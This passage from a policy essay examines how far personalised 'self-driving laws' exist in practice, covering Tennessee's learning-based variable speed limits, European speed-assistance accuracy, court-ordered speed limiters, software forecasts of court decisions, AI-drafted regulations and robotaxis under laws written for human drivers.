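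That uniformity is deliberate. During trials of a 60 mph limit to reduce air pollution, even electric cars had to slow down. Highways England's *Air quality speed limit trials* explains that, for practical and safety reasons, cars cannot follow different limits on the same stretch of road. Authorities do make exceptions for broad groups. Lorries often have lower limits than cars, and New South Wales in Australia restricts learners and first-stage provisional drivers to 90 km/h on roads where others may go faster. But these limits depend on one or two facts that the driver already knows, and no software estimates her personal risk.

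Tennessee has come closest to the machine that Casey and Niblett described. Since 8 March 2024, software trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program improves by trial and error, has chosen the limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*, the engineers explain that each of 67 controllers picks 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph every 30 seconds. During training in a traffic simulator, each choice earned a score:

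*r* = *w*ₐ·*r*ₐ + *w*ₛ·*r*ₛ + *w*ₘ·*r*ₘ

The first term penalizes a high limit in congested traffic, the second rewards limits that step down smoothly before a queue, and the third rewards a high limit when the road is clear. The three *w*s are weights, much like *a* and *b* in the earlier worked example, but the engineers chose them without a vote by any legislature. The safety term measures how smoothly traffic slows down and leaves out injuries, so no one had to decide how many hours of travel are worth an injury.

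The software also works within fixed rules set by people. Under a national manual on road signs, the limit can drop by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next, so consecutive signs can show 70, 60, 50 but not 70, 50, 30. The software cannot choose a limit that breaks this rule, and further safeguards override it about 2% of the time.

It is less clear how much these limits affect how people drive. Zhang and colleagues call the system regulatory, but they trained it assuming that only 5% of drivers would comply, because they expected low compliance on that road. They add that drivers who comply also slow the cars behind them, so the limits could affect more than 5% of drivers.

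Their early data showed a 26% fall in the crash rate. A later evaluation, summarized in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026), found a 14% fall while the variable limits were active, from 18.4 crashes a month to 15.8. Secondary crashes, which happen in the aftermath of an earlier crash, fell by half, from 7.2 a month to 3.6. The evaluation compares the same road before and after the project, which also added new cameras, message signs and traffic signals that may have contributed to the fall. The "after" period also includes several months before the learning software took over. CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* reports that crashes rose by 12% when the system was inactive. This is only weak evidence that the system reduces crashes,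 because traffic is probably different during the hours when it is inactive.

Comparing the new software with the older algorithm on the same road gives better evidence of the learning's effect. The new software was 14% more accurate in warning of slow traffic ahead and cut the delay in responding to unexpected congestion by 75%.

### The limit on the dashboard

The European Union has required cars to help drivers follow speed limits without changing the limits themselves. Its rules have required intelligent speed assistance in new models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024. The European Commission's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe* lists four forms that manufacturers can choose from: a sound, a vibration, a push back from the accelerator pedal, or gentle automatic slowing. The driver can override all of them. The limit shown on the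 dashboard has no legal force of its own, since it only repeats the one already set by the road sign or traffic code.

Intelligent speed assist is also often wrong where the speed limit changes. Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, reports tests of three cars by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organization. European approval tests measure the share of the distance over which a car shows the correct limit, and the worst of the three cars scored 91.3%. At the places where the limit changed, Thatcham found that the same car was right only 74.3% of the time. The best car scored 98.4% by distance and 90.3% by changes. A car that shows the right limit along ten miles of motorway and the wrong one just after the exit scores well by distance, although the driver needed it mainly at the exit. All three cars sometimes showed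 limits that do not exist in Britain, such as 5 or 100 mph.

For now, a driver can correct such a mistake by reading the road sign. Under a self-driving law, her limit would appear only on the dashboard, and she would have no sign to check it against.

Devices that restrain the car reduced speeding in trials in New York and London. New York City fitted them to 500 of its own vehicles, which then covered 2.9 million miles. *New York trial confirms ISA effectiveness* (2024), from the European road safety group ETSC, reports that these vehicles spent 64% less time than a control group driving more than 11 mph over the limit. The London trial, on 360 vehicles, found a 62% reduction in speeding. The New York comparison was fairly careful. Landsman's *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation* (2024) describes matching each of 270 vehicles with a similar one without the device,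 in 160 cases of the same make, model and year and from the same city agency. Still, the drivers were mostly at work in their employer's vehicles, and the result concerns speeding, so the effect on crashes has to be inferred. We can also learn little from it about the sounds and vibrations used in Europe, which drivers can ignore.

### Speed limiters for convicted drivers

Several American jurisdictions now require people with bad driving records to use these devices. The District of Columbia began in October 2025. Its programme covers aggravated reckless driving, which includes driving 30 mph or more over the limit, according to the District's motor vehicle agency (DC DMV, 2025).

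Virginia followed on 1 July 2026. The Virginia General Assembly's *Intelligent Speed Assistance Program established* (2025) lets a judge order a limiter for 60 days to six months after certain reckless driving convictions. If the driver was caught at more than 100 mph, the judge must order a limiter or suspend the licence. Illegal racing can lead to up to two years with a limiter. Drivers who collect 18 penalty points within a year can choose between a 90-day suspension and nine months with a limiter.

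About 100 Virginians had limiters by early November, according to Hurd (2026), in *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'*. The device stops the car from accelerating past the speed limit but cannot brake it. The driver can exceed the limit by 5 mph for 30 seconds twice per journey, for example to merge. Some users have complained that satellite positioning mistakes which road they are on, so a car on a 65 mph highway may be held to the 35 mph limit of the street beside it.

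The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 1596* (2025), which takes effect in 2029, makes the driver bear the risk when a speed limiter allows too high a speed. She "remains exclusively responsible" for driving lawfully, and the duty to use a limiter is no defence to a traffic violation. If an outdated map lets her do 45 in a 35 zone, she gets the ticket. This is a harsh answer to Eliot's problem of late and faulty directives, though it is easier to defend while the driver can still read the road sign. The act also requires an override that she can use three times a month.

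Other states are following. Boleman (2026) reports in *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers* that Maryland's pilot was due to start in October 2026. Georgia's governor, however, vetoed a similar bill. Illinois adopted a law in June for drivers who commit two offences within a year, Miletich reports in *Pritzker signs plan requiring speed control devices for reckless drivers*. New York has authorized a pilot in New York City for drivers with at least 16 speed-camera tickets in a year, according to the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Stop Super Speeders Act Included in State Budget* (2026).

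These laws are personal in who must have the device, which a court or agency decides from a driver's record of past offences. The speed limit is the same for everybody, but drivers with the device cannot easily break it. The programmes therefore come closer to Casey and Niblett's "dystopian vision" than to a micro-directive. Supporters would reply that the realistic alternative is a suspended licence, which many people ignore. The Washington act cites an estimate that more than 70% of people with suspended licences keep driving.

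### Forecasts of what a court will decide

Well before 2016, software could predict the decisions of at least one court better than lawyers could. *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (2004), by Ruger, Kim and colleagues, compared predictions by legal experts and a simple statistical model for the United States Supreme Court's term that began in 2002. The model got 75% of the outcomes right and the experts 59%. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2017), by Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, tested a model on about 28,000 of the Court's decisions over nearly two centuries. Using only information available before each decision, the model was right about 70% of the time.

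Blue J's reported 95% accuracy on whether a worker is an employee or a contractor is hard to compare with the much lower figures for predicting Supreme Court decisions. The Supreme Court mostly takes disputes on which lower courts disagree, whereas Canadian tax judgments, as Niblett said, are very consistent. An accuracy figure also needs a baseline. If 80% of the workers in the test cases were employees, a program that always answered "employee" would score 80%. To show that Blue J beat lawyers, someone would have had to test tax lawyers on the same unseen cases.

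Blue J now sells an assistant, launched in 2023, that uses a language model to answer tax research questions in prose and cites its sources. It covers many more subjects than the older software did, but a written answer is harder to score than a forecast of who will win a case.

A model may also reason well about law and still be a poor predictor of judges. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to American federal judges. GPT-4o's decisions followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant was, whereas the judges had been swayed by sympathy and not by precedent. A newer model might imitate judges better if asked to. But predicting what a court will do requires accounting for the judges' habits, including the bad ones, which is presumably unnecessary when writing a self-driving law.

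A private forecast does not bind anyone, however accurate it is. If Blue J's software classifies a worker as a contractor and the court disagrees, the employer still owes the tax, though the forecast may help the employer show that it took care and so avoid a penalty. The software is also designed to match past judgments. A directive would need a statute or an agency to give the answer legal effect.

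Britain has partly done this for the same question. Its tax authority, HMRC, offers a free online questionnaire called Check Employment Status for Tax, and promises to stand by the result if the user's answers are accurate and follow its guidance. Users get a result for their own case before the work starts, although a tribunal can still decide otherwise. Officials wrote the questions from existing case law, so the tool doesn't take account of new disputes until someone revises it. It also sometimes gives no answer, usually in the borderline cases where people most need one.

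Contracts have remained the more promising field, perhaps because private parties can make a machine's answer binding by agreeing to it. Casey and Niblett returned to contracts in *Self-Driving Contracts and AI* (2024), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook.

### Machines that draft legal texts

In April 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to use AI in lawmaking. The announced system would link federal and local laws with court rulings and public services, track the effects of laws on the population and the economy, and suggest amendments. At the launch, the government forecast that the system would shorten the legislative process by up to 70%.

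The plan partly resembles self-driving law, because data about a law's effects would prompt changes to it. But the machine only suggests the changes, and even a fast amendment must still be enacted. Federal laws in the Emirates need the approval of the country's rulers, and until they give it the old text applies to everyone.

American agencies have used AI mainly to find rules to remove. In July 2025 *The Washington Post* described a tool built by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, to sort through about 200,000 federal regulations. The team planned to eliminate roughly half of them. The housing department had reportedly used the tool on more than 1,000 sections of regulations in under two weeks, and an employee there said it had misread the law in places. In January 2026 *ProPublica* reported that the transportation department planned to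 draft new regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule.

In all these cases officials choose the objective and remain responsible for the text. Before an American agency changes or repeals a rule, it usually has to publish the proposal and consider public comments. People harmed by the final rule can challenge it in court. Officials may approve drafts they have barely read, like the senior judge who signs hundreds of judgments, but courts can at least strike down a rule if the agency cannot give adequate reasons for it.

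Cheaper drafting could even make traditional law more attractive. In the invented figures used earlier, if AI cut the cost of writing the simple rule from 1,000 to 100, the rule would be cheaper than the standard from the first case and would need no personal data or dashboard. The saving would be smaller in practice, because much of the 1,000 pays for deciding what the rule should be, and that decision would remain even if a language model produced a fluent draft in minutes.

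### Driverless cars under laws written for drivers

Self-driving cars have spread faster than self-driving laws. According to *Regulating Robotaxis*, an article in the *Southern California Law Review*, the leading American company, Waymo, was providing more than 400,000 driverless taxi trips a week by the spring of 2026. Waymo belongs to Google's parent company and was operating in Atlanta, Austin, San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Miami.

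A driverless car would be ideal for micro-directives. Robinson's 3,240,000 speed limits would bewilder a person, but a car could look up the right one in a fraction of a second. The car already records its location and speed, which removes much of the objection to monitoring drivers, although passengers and passers-by still have reason to worry about its cameras. *Regulating Robotaxis* adds that a few fleet owners can follow complex rules more easily than millions of car owners can, and that regulators may meet less political resistance when they impose burdens on fleet owners.

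States have so far used ordinary legal tools. California wrote regulations specifically for robotaxis, and Arizona applied its existing regulations for ride-hailing companies. The article's proposals include charges for distance and congestion, which could vary with traffic as a self-driving law would. But it also proposes "rider-neutral" fares, which run against personalization because a company could not charge two passengers different prices for the same trip based on what it knows about them.

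Much of the older law does not fit these cars. Hubbard and Starger (2025), in *The Collision Course Between Outdated State Laws and Automated Vehicles*, conducted what they call the first comprehensive empirical study of the problem. They found that more than 40,000 of the hundreds of thousands of provisions regulating traditional vehicles across the fifty states are unclear or ineffective when there is no human driver. For instance, a law that requires the driver to stay at the scene of a crash and give her name has no obvious meaning for an empty car.

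Hubbard and Starger conclude that new legal definitions of "driver" and "operator" would fix more than 80% of these laws. That leaves roughly 8,000 that require a policy decision. Most states had done nothing of their own to prepare, and those that had acted passed inconsistent laws. They want the federal government to develop model provisions with the states and pay states to adopt them, as it did with commercial driver licences.

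The count should be read with care, because an unclear provision may cause no trouble in practice, and the taxis run every day despite it. Even so, most legislatures had not done the easy part of the repair, which is to change a few definitions and requires no predictive technology or personal data. To pass a self-driving law, the same legislatures would have to agree on numerical weights for time, money and injury.
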